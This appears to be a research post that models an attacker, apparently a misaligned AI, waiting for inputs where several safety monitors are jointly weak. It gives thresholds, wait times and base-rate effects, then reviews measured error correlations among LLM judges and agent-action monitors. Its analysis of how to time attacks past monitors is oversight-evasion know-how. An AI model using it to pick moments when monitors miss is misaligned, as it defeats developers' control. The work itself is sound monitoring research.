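Let a be the probability that monitor A misses an attack on the current input, and b the same for monitor B. Suppose a and b vary independently from one opportunity to the next, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker knows both values and attacks whenever a·b, its chance of getting past both monitors, is at least t. Each monitor misses half of all random attacks, which is worse than any developer would want, but this assumption keeps the integrals short.

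An attacker that strikes at random succeeds 25% of the time, because a and b are independent and each averages one half. For the attacker with a threshold, start with S, the share of opportunities it uses. For a given a, it attacks if b is at least t/a. This has probability 1 − t/a when a is above t, and it can't happen when a is below t. Averaging over a gives

S = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − t/a) da = 1 − t + t·ln t

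The average wait, counting the opportunity that the attacker finally uses, is 1/S.

Next comes M, the share of all opportunities that end in a joint miss. Here each attack counts in proportion to its chance of success, a·b. For a given a, integrating a·b over b from t/a to 1 gives a/2 − t²/(2a). Integrating that over a gives

M = ∫ₜ¹ [a/2 − t²/(2a)] da = (1 − t²)/4 + (t²/2)·ln t

The joint miss rate under attack is J = M/S. With a threshold of 0.5, S is 0.153 and M is 0.101, so J is 66% and the average wait is 6.5 opportunities. Other thresholds work the same way:

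| Threshold t | Average wait (opportunities) | Joint miss rate | Joint misses per 1,000 opportunities | Flagged attacks per 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25% | 250 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 66% | 101 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 87% | 18.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 193 | 93% | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Waiting for six or seven opportunities raises the attacker's success rate by 41 percentage points, while extending the wait from 47 to 193 opportunities adds only about 7. But waiting reduces the total number of successes. Over 1,000 opportunities, an attacker with a threshold of 0.9 gets past both monitors about five times, compared with 250 times for one that attacks at every opportunity. Whether the patient attacker is more dangerous depends on how much harm a single success can do and what happens after a monitor flags an attack.

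Nearly all of the increase comes from the miss-rate factor. At a threshold of 0.5, each monitor misses 81% of the chosen attacks, up from 50%. Multiplying 81% by itself gives slightly more than the true joint miss rate of 66%.

The two monitors in this example are fully independent, but against an attacker with a threshold of 0.9, their independence makes the wait about ten times as long and barely lowers the success rate. If B were a copy of A, so that b always equaled a, this attacker would succeed 95% of the time instead of 93%, after an average wait of 19 opportunities instead of 193. Random attacks would succeed 33% of the time instead of 25%.

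Each added monitor of the same kind makes the attacker wait much longer but only slightly lowers the success rate. With the threshold still at 0.9, the average wait is 10 opportunities for one monitor, 193 for two and about 5,550 for three, while the success rate falls from 95% to 93% to 92%. For a threshold t close to 1, the wait with k monitors is roughly k!/(1 − t)^k. This is because the product of the miss probabilities can reach t only if their shortfalls from 1 add up to no more than about 1 − t, and a fraction (1 − t)^k/k! of all possible combinations meet that condition.

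### Short streams of opportunities

These averages assume that the stream never ends. The wait varies a great deal, and an attacker that holds out for a 90% chance but has only 100 opportunities will find an acceptable one about 40% of the time. It would do better to accept lower chances as the end approaches.

Mathematicians have studied this as the Cayley-Moser problem, in which a seller receives at most n offers, one at a time, and must accept or refuse each on the spot. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (2025) gives the standard solution. If X is a random offer and μₙ is the expected sale price under the best policy, then

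μ₀ = 0 and μₙ = E[max(X, μₙ₋₁)]

The seller accepts an offer if it is at least as good as what the remaining offers are worth on average. For an attacker that can attack once, the offer is the chance of success, a·b. Writing m for μₙ₋₁ and using the two integrals above, the recursion becomes

μₙ = 1/4 + (3/4)·m² − (1/2)·m²·ln m

With a single opportunity, the attacker has to use it and succeeds 25% of the time. With two, it uses the first if the chance of success is at least 25% and otherwise waits for the second, which raises its overall success rate to 34%. The rate is 48% with five opportunities, 58% with ten, 84% with 100 and 95% with 1,000.

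For an AI system that handles only a handful of tasks, random attacks may therefore give a tolerable estimate, though still too low. This is less true of longer deployments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If the difficulty of the inputs varies during the deployment, an attacker also has a wider choice of when to attack.

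### More monitors, fewer openings

Good monitors probably have miss functions that are low almost everywhere and high in a few places. In the extreme case, a monitor is blind on a fraction p of inputs, meaning it misses every attack there, and it catches every attack on the rest. If k such monitors are blind on independently chosen sets of inputs, an attack succeeds only where all k are blind, which is a fraction p^k of inputs. With three monitors, each blind on 10% of inputs, this is one input in 1,000.

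If the attacker sees N opportunities, drawn independently, the probability that all of them lack such an opening is (1 − p^k)^N. The probability of at least one opening is therefore

1 − (1 − p^k)^N

For p = 0.1 this gives:

| Monitors | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

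A developer who tests the three monitors on random attacks will find that one attack in 1,000 gets through. The product estimate gives the same figure, and both are correct for random attacks. But an attacker that can recognise jointly weak inputs and waits for one will succeed on every attack it makes. Such inputs appear once in 1,000 opportunities on average, which determines how long the attacker has to wait. The coding assistant with a thousand opportunities a day would see about one a day, while a test with only 100 tasks would contain none about nine times out of ten.

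Independence between monitors is still valuable because it makes openings rare, but it doesn't give each attack a 99.9% chance of being caught. A developer who wants protection from a patient attacker has to make openings so rare that one is unlikely to occur during the system's lifetime.

The number of monitors this takes follows from a simple bound. The probability of at least one opening among N opportunities can't exceed the expected number of openings, N·p^k. To keep it below some small δ, it is enough that N·p^k ≤ δ. Dividing by N and taking logarithms gives

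k ≥ ln(N/δ) / ln(1/p)

The coding assistant reaches a million opportunities in less than three years. With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, N/δ is then 100 million, and eight monitors are needed. A thousand opportunities require five. The number of monitors grows only with the logarithm of N, so at p = 0.1 one more monitor covers ten times as many opportunities. Better monitors reduce the number needed. For a million opportunities, four are enough if each is blind on 1% of inputs, while 27 are needed if each is blind on half.

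Using eight monitors also produces more false alarms. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the rest, then together they flag 7.7% of them. The coding assistant's developer would have to look into 77 false alarms a day, instead of 10 with one monitor.

The formula also depends heavily on the monitors' blind inputs being independent. Suppose that one input in 10,000 defeats every monitor that could be added, perhaps because it gives no sign that the action is harmful. Then a million opportunities contain about 100 openings, however large k is. To meet the target of δ = 0.01, such inputs would have to be rarer than one in 100 million. By the rule for failure-free testing used earlier, demonstrating this with 99% confidence would take about 460 million tests without a single such input. Eight monitors are therefore a minimum under generous assumptions, and using eight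 does not guarantee that the target is met.

The assumption that opportunities are independent of one another matters less. Real tasks tend to come in related batches, so openings may too. If openings always came ten at a time, the chance of at least one in 1,000 opportunities would fall from 63% to 9.5%, though the average number of openings would stay the same. The bound N·p^k holds whether or not opportunities are independent.

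Assuming that monitors catch no attacks on their weakest inputs is also pessimistic. If each of k monitors still catches 20% of attacks on its weakest inputs, and their misses are independent once the input is fixed, the attacker's success rate cannot exceed 0.8^k, however long the attacker waits. That is 64% for two monitors, 51% for three and 17% for eight. Adding monitors then makes inputs on which all of them are weak rarer, and also catches more of the attacks that use those inputs. A developer gains a lot by making sure that a monitor has some chance of catching an attack even on its weakest inputs, although this barely changes the monitor's average miss rate.

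### Imperfect knowledge

So far the attacker has known exactly where the monitors are weak. Now suppose its knowledge is imperfect. One input in 1,000 is jointly weak, as with the three monitors above, and attacks on all other inputs fail. The attacker recognises 90% of the jointly weak inputs but also mistakes 1% of the others for jointly weak ones.

In a million opportunities there are 1,000 jointly weak inputs, of which the attacker recognises 900. Of the 999,000 others, it wrongly picks out 9,990. If it attacks on all 10,890, it is right only 8% of the time. Its success rate depends mostly on how often it makes this mistake:

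| Other inputs mistaken for jointly weak | Correct picks per million | Wrong picks per million | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

This is Bayes' theorem at work. Let q be the share of inputs that are jointly weak, r the share of those that the attacker recognises, and f the share of other inputs that it mistakes for them. The probability that an input it picks really is jointly weak is

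q·r / [q·r + (1 − q)·f]

When q is small, almost every input belongs to the other group, so even a low f produces more wrong picks than there are right ones to find. People tend to overlook this effect, which Axelsson (2000) illustrates in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is 99% accurate. If the disease affects about one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

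Axelsson used the argument to explain why intrusion detectors struggle: real intrusions are so rare that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, applied the same argument to attackers, who also have false positives when they attack targets without gain. He was writing about fraudsters choosing among people, but his expressions for the numbers of good and bad targets attacked have the same form as the counts in the table.

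Under the theorem, the odds that a picked input is jointly weak are the odds for any input, q to 1 − q, multiplied by r/f. If q is one in 1,000, an attacker needs an r/f of 999 for half of its picks to be jointly weak. Adding a fourth monitor that is blind on its own independent 10% of inputs would cut q to one in 10,000 and raise the required r/f to 9,999. Each such monitor therefore makes the attacker wait ten times longer and raises the r/f it needs roughly tenfold.

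In Herley's model the attacker loses even more than this, because it also becomes more cautious. He considers an attacker that can tell a randomly chosen good target from a bad one 90% of the time and gains nine times as much from a success as it loses on a failure. Its most profitable policy is to attack about 82% of the good targets if one target in ten is good, but only 34% of them if one in a hundred is. Successful attacks therefore fall by a factor of 24, although good targets are only ten times rarer. The size of the fall depends on how the attacker's evidence is distributed, so the factor of 24 doesn't carry over to monitors. But an attacker facing monitors probably also becomes more cautious as good targets get rarer, as long as it loses something when an attack fails.

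If an attacker has a long enough stream of opportunities, missing most of the jointly weak inputs only delays it, but mistaking other inputs for jointly weak ones gets it caught. Suppose it sets a stricter standard, so that it recognises only 10% of jointly weak inputs but mistakes just one in 100,000 of the others for them. It is then right 91% of the time, slightly more often than in the last row of the table, though it has to wait about 9,100 opportunities for each attack instead of 1,000.

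The effect also depends on whether the attacker can recognise each monitor's weaknesses separately or only inputs on which all the monitors are weak. The 90% and 1% above refer to jointly weak inputs as a group. If the attacker instead has knowledge of that quality about each of the three monitors, with independent errors, its success rate is much higher. Each monitor is blind on 10% of inputs, so when the attacker judges that one of them is blind, it is right 91% of the time. If it attacks only when it judges that all three are blind, it is right 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91, or about 75%, of the time. The same two percentages gave a success rate of only 8% for jointly weak inputs, because a weakness that occurs on 0.1% of inputs is much harder to identify reliably than one that occurs on 10%. Even with eight monitors, an attacker with separate knowledge of each would be right 47% of the time, though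 it would rarely find an input to attack. A claim that an attacker "recognises weak inputs with 99% accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether those inputs are weak for one monitor or for all of them.

An attacker may be unable to recognise very rare openings. Herley describes a Catch-22 in which an attacker needs many examples of good targets to learn to recognise them, but can't find enough until it has learned. The argument is weaker for attackers that don't have to learn by trial and error, and a developer has little basis for estimating r and f. It therefore seems sensible to calculate the success rate for several values of f, as in the table, and to treat the attacker with perfect knowledge as the upper limit.

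### Costly delay

Waiting is free in the calculations so far. In practice it may cost the attacker something, for example because the harm is worth less to it later. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on when to stop a random process, treats the case in which a seller pays a fixed cost c for each new offer. The best rule is then to accept the first offer of at least V, where V satisfies

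E[max(X − V, 0)] = c

The left side is the average amount by which one more offer would beat V, so the seller keeps waiting only while that gain exceeds the cost. In this setting, V stays the same however long the seller has waited.

For an attacker facing one monitor whose miss probability is uniform between 0 and 1, the rule gives V = 1 − √(2c), where c is the loss from passing up one opportunity, as a fraction of the value of a successful attack. If the attacker loses half a percent of that value each time, it holds out for a 90% chance of success. With the same loss, it accepts a 70% chance against the two independent monitors described at the beginning. It then succeeds on about 80% of its attacks, after an average wait of 20 opportunities. Holding out for 90% against both monitors would make sense only if the attacker lost less than about 1/5,800 of the value of a successful attack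 with each opportunity it passed up.

The risk that the stream will end has much the same effect. Suppose that after each opportunity there is a fixed probability that no more will come, perhaps because the developer retires the system. Against the two uniform monitors, an attacker with a single attack does best with a threshold of 0.5 if that probability is about 4.6%. A threshold of 0.9 is best only if the probability is as low as one in 5,300. The very high success rates in the first table therefore apply to an attacker that loses almost nothing by waiting.

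An attacker's information about the monitors may also go out of date. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a country that has a secret means of exploiting a weakness in a rival's computers and must decide when to use it. The persistence of this means is the probability that it will still work next year if left unused, and its stealth is the probability that it will still work after use. The stakes vary from year to year, and the country acts when they reach a threshold. The same logic applies if the chance of success varies instead.

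Persistence and stealth both make the resource more valuable, but persistence favors waiting while stealth favors acting sooner. In one example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, stealth is half of persistence, and the future counts for 10% less each year. With a persistence of 0.1, the best policy is to act at once, whatever the stakes. With a persistence of 1, the best policy is to wait for stakes of at least 4. Raising stealth lowers this threshold, because the attacker has less reason to save a resource that can survive being used. A developer who changes the monitors often would lower the persistence of whatever the attacker knows, which should lead the attacker to act sooner and on worse opportunities.

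Axelrod and Iliev also find that waiting benefits an attacker more when the stakes are very uneven, and that an attacker whose stakes never vary should act as early and as often as possible. The equivalent for monitors is a miss function with the same value on every input. Waiting then gains nothing, and the random-input joint miss rate is correct for every attacker. When stakes are very uneven, they warn against judging vulnerability from what happens at low or moderate stakes, because a capable attacker may be waiting for higher ones.

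### When a flag ends the attacker's chances

A developer who catches an AI system attempting something harmful will probably shut it down or severely restrict it, so a flagged attack has almost no stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's terms. As an example of misjudging stealth, they give China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports at the time, and Japan released the captain within days. But Japan, the United States and others responded by investing in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to save it for higher stakes.

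If the first flag stops the attacker for good, an attacker with a joint miss rate of J can expect J/(1 − J) successes before being caught. Against the two uniform monitors, this is a third of a success for random attacks, about 2 with a threshold of 0.5, 6 with a threshold of 0.8 and 14 with a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the wait four times as long and only raises the joint miss rate from 87% to 93%, but it more than doubles the expected number of successes. Those 14 successes take about 2,900 opportunities on average, so a shorter deployment would reduce the number.

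The attacker's poor knowledge protects the developer much more in this situation. If the attacker in the earlier example mistakes 1% of other inputs for jointly weak ones, it can expect 0.09 successes before its first flag. It can expect 0.9 if that error rate is 0.1%, and 9 if it is 0.01%. The attacker also can't improve its judgement by experimenting, because it can't try again after an experiment fails.

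Such an attacker may decide not to attack at all. In Herley's model, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds C/(G + C), where G is the gain from a success and C the loss from a failure. If G and C are equal, the attacker needs a chance of more than 50%, so one that is right 47% of the time will hold back. Brown and Cox similarly point out that better information can make attacks less frequent. Their attacker with the 30% plan and the 60% plan always attacks if it can't find out more. If it can learn in advance whether each plan would work, it attacks only 72% of the time, because in the other 28% both would fail.

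A heavy penalty for being caught therefore reduces the number of attacks, often to none, but it also makes the attacker pickier, so the attacks that still occur are more likely to succeed. With no penalty, attacks are more frequent but less likely to succeed. Herley observes that an attacker who loses nothing by failing, as is nearly true of spammers, should attack everyone. Against the two uniform monitors, that attacker has the lowest joint miss rate in the first table, 25%, but the most joint misses, 250 in every 1,000 opportunities.

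## What tests on fixed inputs show about AI monitors

The monitors in these calculations were hypothetical, but researchers have also measured how much the errors of real language models overlap. These tests nearly always use fixed inputs, meaning that every model reads the same set of cases, collected in advance and not picked because the models are weak on them. Such tests estimate how much a second monitor adds if no attacker is choosing when to attack.

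### Models that give the same wrong answer

The largest surveys use exam questions, because public leaderboards already hold the answers of hundreds of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Helm questions have three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

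Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a company adds only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, and sharing a company adds 7. Some of the agreement has no known explanation. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has announced a connection between them.

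This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use one that includes it. Let c_obs be the probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp the same probability for two independent models that are equally accurate. Their similarity score is then

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

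The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. For two monitors that either flag or miss each attack and have equal miss rates, it equals the correlation coefficient used earlier.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, and found that the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge can't mark down an error that it would have made itself. (This matters less for a monitor looking for deliberate attacks, because an AI system that intends harm isn't making a mistake.)

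Neither survey gives a joint miss rate. The 60% figure has no counterpart for monitors, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a monitor can miss an attack in only one way. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, which could lead good models to choose the same one. Still, the surveys make it hard to assume that models from different companies err independently, or that shared errors will go away as models improve.

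### Panels of judges

Researchers often have several language models vote on the same case, hoping that the models' errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

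Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, multiplying the nine error rates would give the share of pairs on which all nine are wrong, about 0.04 in 1,000. The actual number was 51 in 1,000, about 1,300 times as many.

Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula that survey statisticians use when respondents resemble one another. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of r, the effective number of judges is

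k / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the formula gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, so the average of the nine votes is about as noisy as the average of 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so adding more similar judges could never reduce the noise below that of about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%.

The result was stable. The effective number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other collections of sentences, and 1.99 when the judges had to pick the better of two answers. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. Judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies, and none of the three most correlated pairs came from the same company.

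Ambiguity in some of the sentences is probably only a small part of why the judges were wrong together. On an ambiguous sentence, the judges may have been marked wrong for sharing a defensible reading that most people did not choose. But when Kohli repeated the calculation for the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67.

When a single flag stops an action, the important measure is how often all the judges are wrong together, but an effective number of judges describes the average of their votes. Two independent judges with typical error rates for this panel would both be wrong about 11% of the time, and raising the typical rate to the power 2.18, the panel's effective number, gives 8.6%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of cases, so the panel avoided joint errors somewhat better than its effective number suggests. That rate is still very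 far above the estimate from multiplying the nine error rates together, which assumes the judges err independently.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges, using five small models with freely available weights and giving each two sets of instructions. On 1,133 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. They then tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three much stronger models from different companies. These models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard each comparison was for the small models left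 the correlation among the strong models almost unchanged.

Two of the strong judges are both wrong far less often than two of the small models, even though the strong judges' errors are more correlated. By the correlation formula given earlier, two judges with an error rate of R and a correlation of r are both wrong with probability R² + r·R(1 − R). This is roughly 5% for two of the strong judges, with R at about 8%, and 16% for two of the small models given the same kind of instructions, with R at 34% and r at 0.20. The product estimate, R², is too low by a factor of about seven for the strong pair and 1.4 for the small pair.

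The advantage disappears on a second collection, which other researchers built for safety training. The strong judges were right 71% of the time, with a correlation of 0.60 between their errors, while the small models were right 65% of the time, with a correlation of 0.29. By the same calculation, both judges in a strong pair would be wrong on about 21% of cases, compared with 19% for a weak pair. These figures are rough because they use group averages, but they suggest that a set of monitors that does well on one kind of case may do no better than a much weaker set on another.

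Hossain and colleagues also showed that the effective number of judges can rise while the panel's decisions become less reliable. Some of the small models tended to favour whichever answer came first, or whichever came second. The researchers reversed the correct label on comparisons where these models already supported the other answer, so that they would be wrong together. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A developer who watched only that number would have thought the panel was improving. Nobody was attacking the judges, but the experiment measured the kind of mismatch between correlation and results that was calculated earlier.

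### Monitors that read an agent's actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests a setup much closer to the one that concerns a developer of AI agents. Yang collected verdicts on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, from four language-model judges and one layer of 174 rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the action's text. Three of the judges are Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and Yang's records identify the fourth as GPT-5.5. The judges did not see each action's written description, because it often revealed the threat.

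The actions come from three collections in Yang's own project. The developers had used the first, with 300 actions, to tune the rules. They wrote the second, with 630, after fixing an earlier version of the rules, but added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The third has 189 actions involving cloud services, databases and similar systems, which the rules do not target. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 are labeled as actions a monitor should block, and a monitor can miss only on these.

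The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.1% of the actions, the product of their miss rates. They both missed the same 29, or 5.2%. The rule layer missed 13.4%, so the same calculation for the rules and Opus gives 1.4%, and both missed seven actions, or 1.3%. The estimate was therefore far too low for the two judges and about right for the rules and Opus.

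Yang turns such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". If n independent monitors each miss a share g of attacks, they all miss a share gⁿ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For monitors with different miss rates, g is their geometric mean, which for two monitors is the square root of the product. Since Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, g is 0.105, and

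n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32

The pair thus provides about a third of a layer more than one judge alone. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n is 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means the two missed the same action slightly less often than independent monitors would. For the panel of nine judges that Kohli tested, the formula gives about 2.6 layers.

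The lowest possible value of n is 1 if the monitors have equal miss rates, and higher if they don't. At worst, the joint miss rate equals the lower of the two miss rates, and when the other is much higher, even this worst case is well below g, which raises n. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97 layers, close to the score for independent monitors, but the lowest possible score was already between 1.83 and 1.88.

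### Two definitions of a miss

The monitors in this experiment could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. A review counts as a catch only if someone is there to do it, and Yang reports every result both ways. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, so its miss rate is 1.4% if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses.

| Monitors | Joint misses if a review is a catch | Layers | Joint misses if a review is a miss | Layers |
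|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 1.40 | 31 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether reviews counted as catches or misses, and counting them as catches favored GPT-5.5 each time. With reviews counted as misses, every pair of judges was still worth fewer layers (1.22 to 1.44) than the rules combined with any one judge (1.86 to 2.09). Pairs that included a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, scored like the other pairs of judges, so using different companies brought little or no benefit.

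The lower rows contain few joint misses. The rules and Opus had seven in 560, so their true joint-miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang set a standard for calling the rules and a judge independent, and none of the four pairs met it. The data show no dependence between the rules and the judges, but they do not establish independence. When each collection is analyzed separately, the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of pair overlap.

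Individual miss rates were also unstable. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in another run. An older version answered nearly half of the batches meant for Opus 5, and usually only the record of which model had served the request showed the switch. The gap between judge pairs and pairs that include the rules persisted through these changes, but it narrowed on a collection of risky commands from another research team, where every monitor missed most of the cases. On those commands, the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

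### What a better monitor adds to a set

Some of the overlap between judges presumably arises because certain actions are hard for any monitor to recognise. Yang tried to estimate how much by scoring each action according to how many of the other monitors missed it, then comparing actions with similar scores. Difficulty accounted for 61.8% of the excess joint misses when the other two judges supplied the score and reviews counted as misses, but 31.8% when the rules helped to supply the score and reviews counted as catches. The data give no reason to prefer one scoring method over another, so the true share remains unknown. The share matters to a developer because replacing one judge with a differently trained one might remove overlap that comes from training but would do little about actions that are hard for every monitor.

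The rules' good results in combination also depended on familiar material. They missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of the first two collections but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third. If a judge's misses are independent of the rules' misses, the rules would also let through about 6% of the attacks that the judge misses in the first two collections, and more than half in the third. The layer count barely reflects this difference, since the rules and a judge still scored between 1.75 and 2.05 on the third collection. It measures how close two monitors' joint miss rate is to the product of their separate miss rates, not how small that product is.

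Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. But any three of the four judges together already caught every harmful action that the new rules caught, so adding the pack to three judges and the old rules caught nothing new.

The pack even made the set look less diverse. On the third collection, the layer count for the rules and GPT-5.5 fell from 1.96 to 1.71, although both still missed the same seven actions. The joint miss rate had not changed, but g had fallen, so the gap between the joint miss rate and the rate expected under independence was wider. A developer who looked only at the rules' accuracy would have thought the set had improved, and one who looked only at the layer count would have thought it had got worse, though it missed the same actions as before.

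By the same measure, adding the original rules helped far more than adding another judge. The three Claude models together missed 32 harmful actions if reviews count as misses. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of them, while the rules caught 28.

### Why near-independence gives no bound against an attacker

The rules and a judge together score about two layers, which is encouraging, but Yang warns that the results "bound nothing about an attacker who targets the joint miss set". Both the rules and Opus missed the same seven actions, and an attacker could choose actions like those.

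The rules missed 75 of the 560 harmful actions. Because the rules are fixed, they will miss the same 75 every time. Opus missed seven of these, or 9.3%, in a single reading. Opus might have a 9.3% chance of missing each of the 75, or it might always miss the same seven and always catch the other 68. A test with one reading of each action can't distinguish these cases, and both give an expected joint miss rate of 1.3% and a score of about two layers.

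In the first case, an attacker that knows the rules and attacks only where they would miss it gets past both monitors 9.3% of the time, about seven times as often as a random attack would. Knowing more about Opus wouldn't help. In the second case, an attacker that can also recognise the seven actions gets past both monitors every time. So even if the estimated joint miss rate of 1.3% is exact, a well-informed attacker could get past both monitors anywhere from 9.3% to 100% of the time.

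These judges probably fall between the two cases. Yang had the Claude models judge 100 of the actions a second time, one by one instead of in batches of ten. Between 6% and 12% of the verdicts on whether to stop the action changed, so at least some misses are due to chance. To find out which ones, a tester would have to run the judges many times on each action they missed together.

Because the rules and Opus miss attacks nearly independently, an attacker has to wait longer for an attack that both miss than for one that both Haiku and Opus miss. Suppose each opportunity allows one attack, drawn at random from actions like the 560. An attack that Haiku and Opus both miss then comes up about once in 19 opportunities, and one that the rules and Opus both miss about once in 80. A coding assistant with a thousand opportunities a day would still have about a dozen each day to make an attack that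 both the rules and Opus miss.

Even a test with no joint misses leaves room for many such openings. In the first of Yang's collections, no judge missed a harmful action that the rules also missed in 129 cases. By the rule for failure-free tests used earlier, we can be 99% confident only that the joint miss rate on similar cases is below about 3.5%. At a thousand opportunities a day, a rate just under that limit would mean about 35 openings a day.

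In the third collection, a change of subject alone raised the rules' miss rate from 6% to 52.9%, without any attacker, which is a further reason for caution. An attacker that writes its own actions also has more freedom than one that only chooses among opportunities, and Yang's tests included no attacker that adapted to the monitors by doing either.

Tests on fixed inputs give a lower limit on how often an attacker with perfect knowledge would succeed, because such an attacker does at least as well as one that attacks at random. If the test cases resemble the opportunities the AI system will have, a joint miss rate of 5.2% for two judges means that this attacker would succeed at least 5.2% of the time. A developer can therefore reject a set of monitors based on a poor result, but a good result isn't enough to approve them for use against an attacker that chooses when to attack.

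### Antivirus engines and malware checked in advance

Antivirus software has a longer record of both kinds of evidence. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied what a user gains by running several antivirus engines and blocking a file if any of them flags it. They used 1,599 pieces of malware collected from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up for attackers to infect. An online service scanned each sample with 32 engines every day for up to 30 days, giving as many as 47,970 tests per engine. Bishop and colleagues dropped the six engines that missed more than 10%, to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining engines.

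None of the remaining 26 engines caught everything, although the best missed the sample in only about three tests in 10,000. Of the 325 possible pairs, 80 (almost 25%) caught every sample on every day, as did 52% of the groups of three. No sample got past more than 14 engines on the same day, so any group of 15 would have caught them all.

These impressive gains are probably real for malware of that kind. But Bishop and colleagues tested only the part of each product that compares files with known malware, and they had no harmless files, so they couldn't count false alarms. Some malware alters itself each time it spreads, so the 1,599 samples may include many versions of the same program. The online service also sent the samples to the antivirus companies, which helped the engines improve during the study. Most importantly, the honeypots collected whatever malware arrived, so the results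 apply to that mixture and not to the files an attacker would send after finding out which ones the engines miss.

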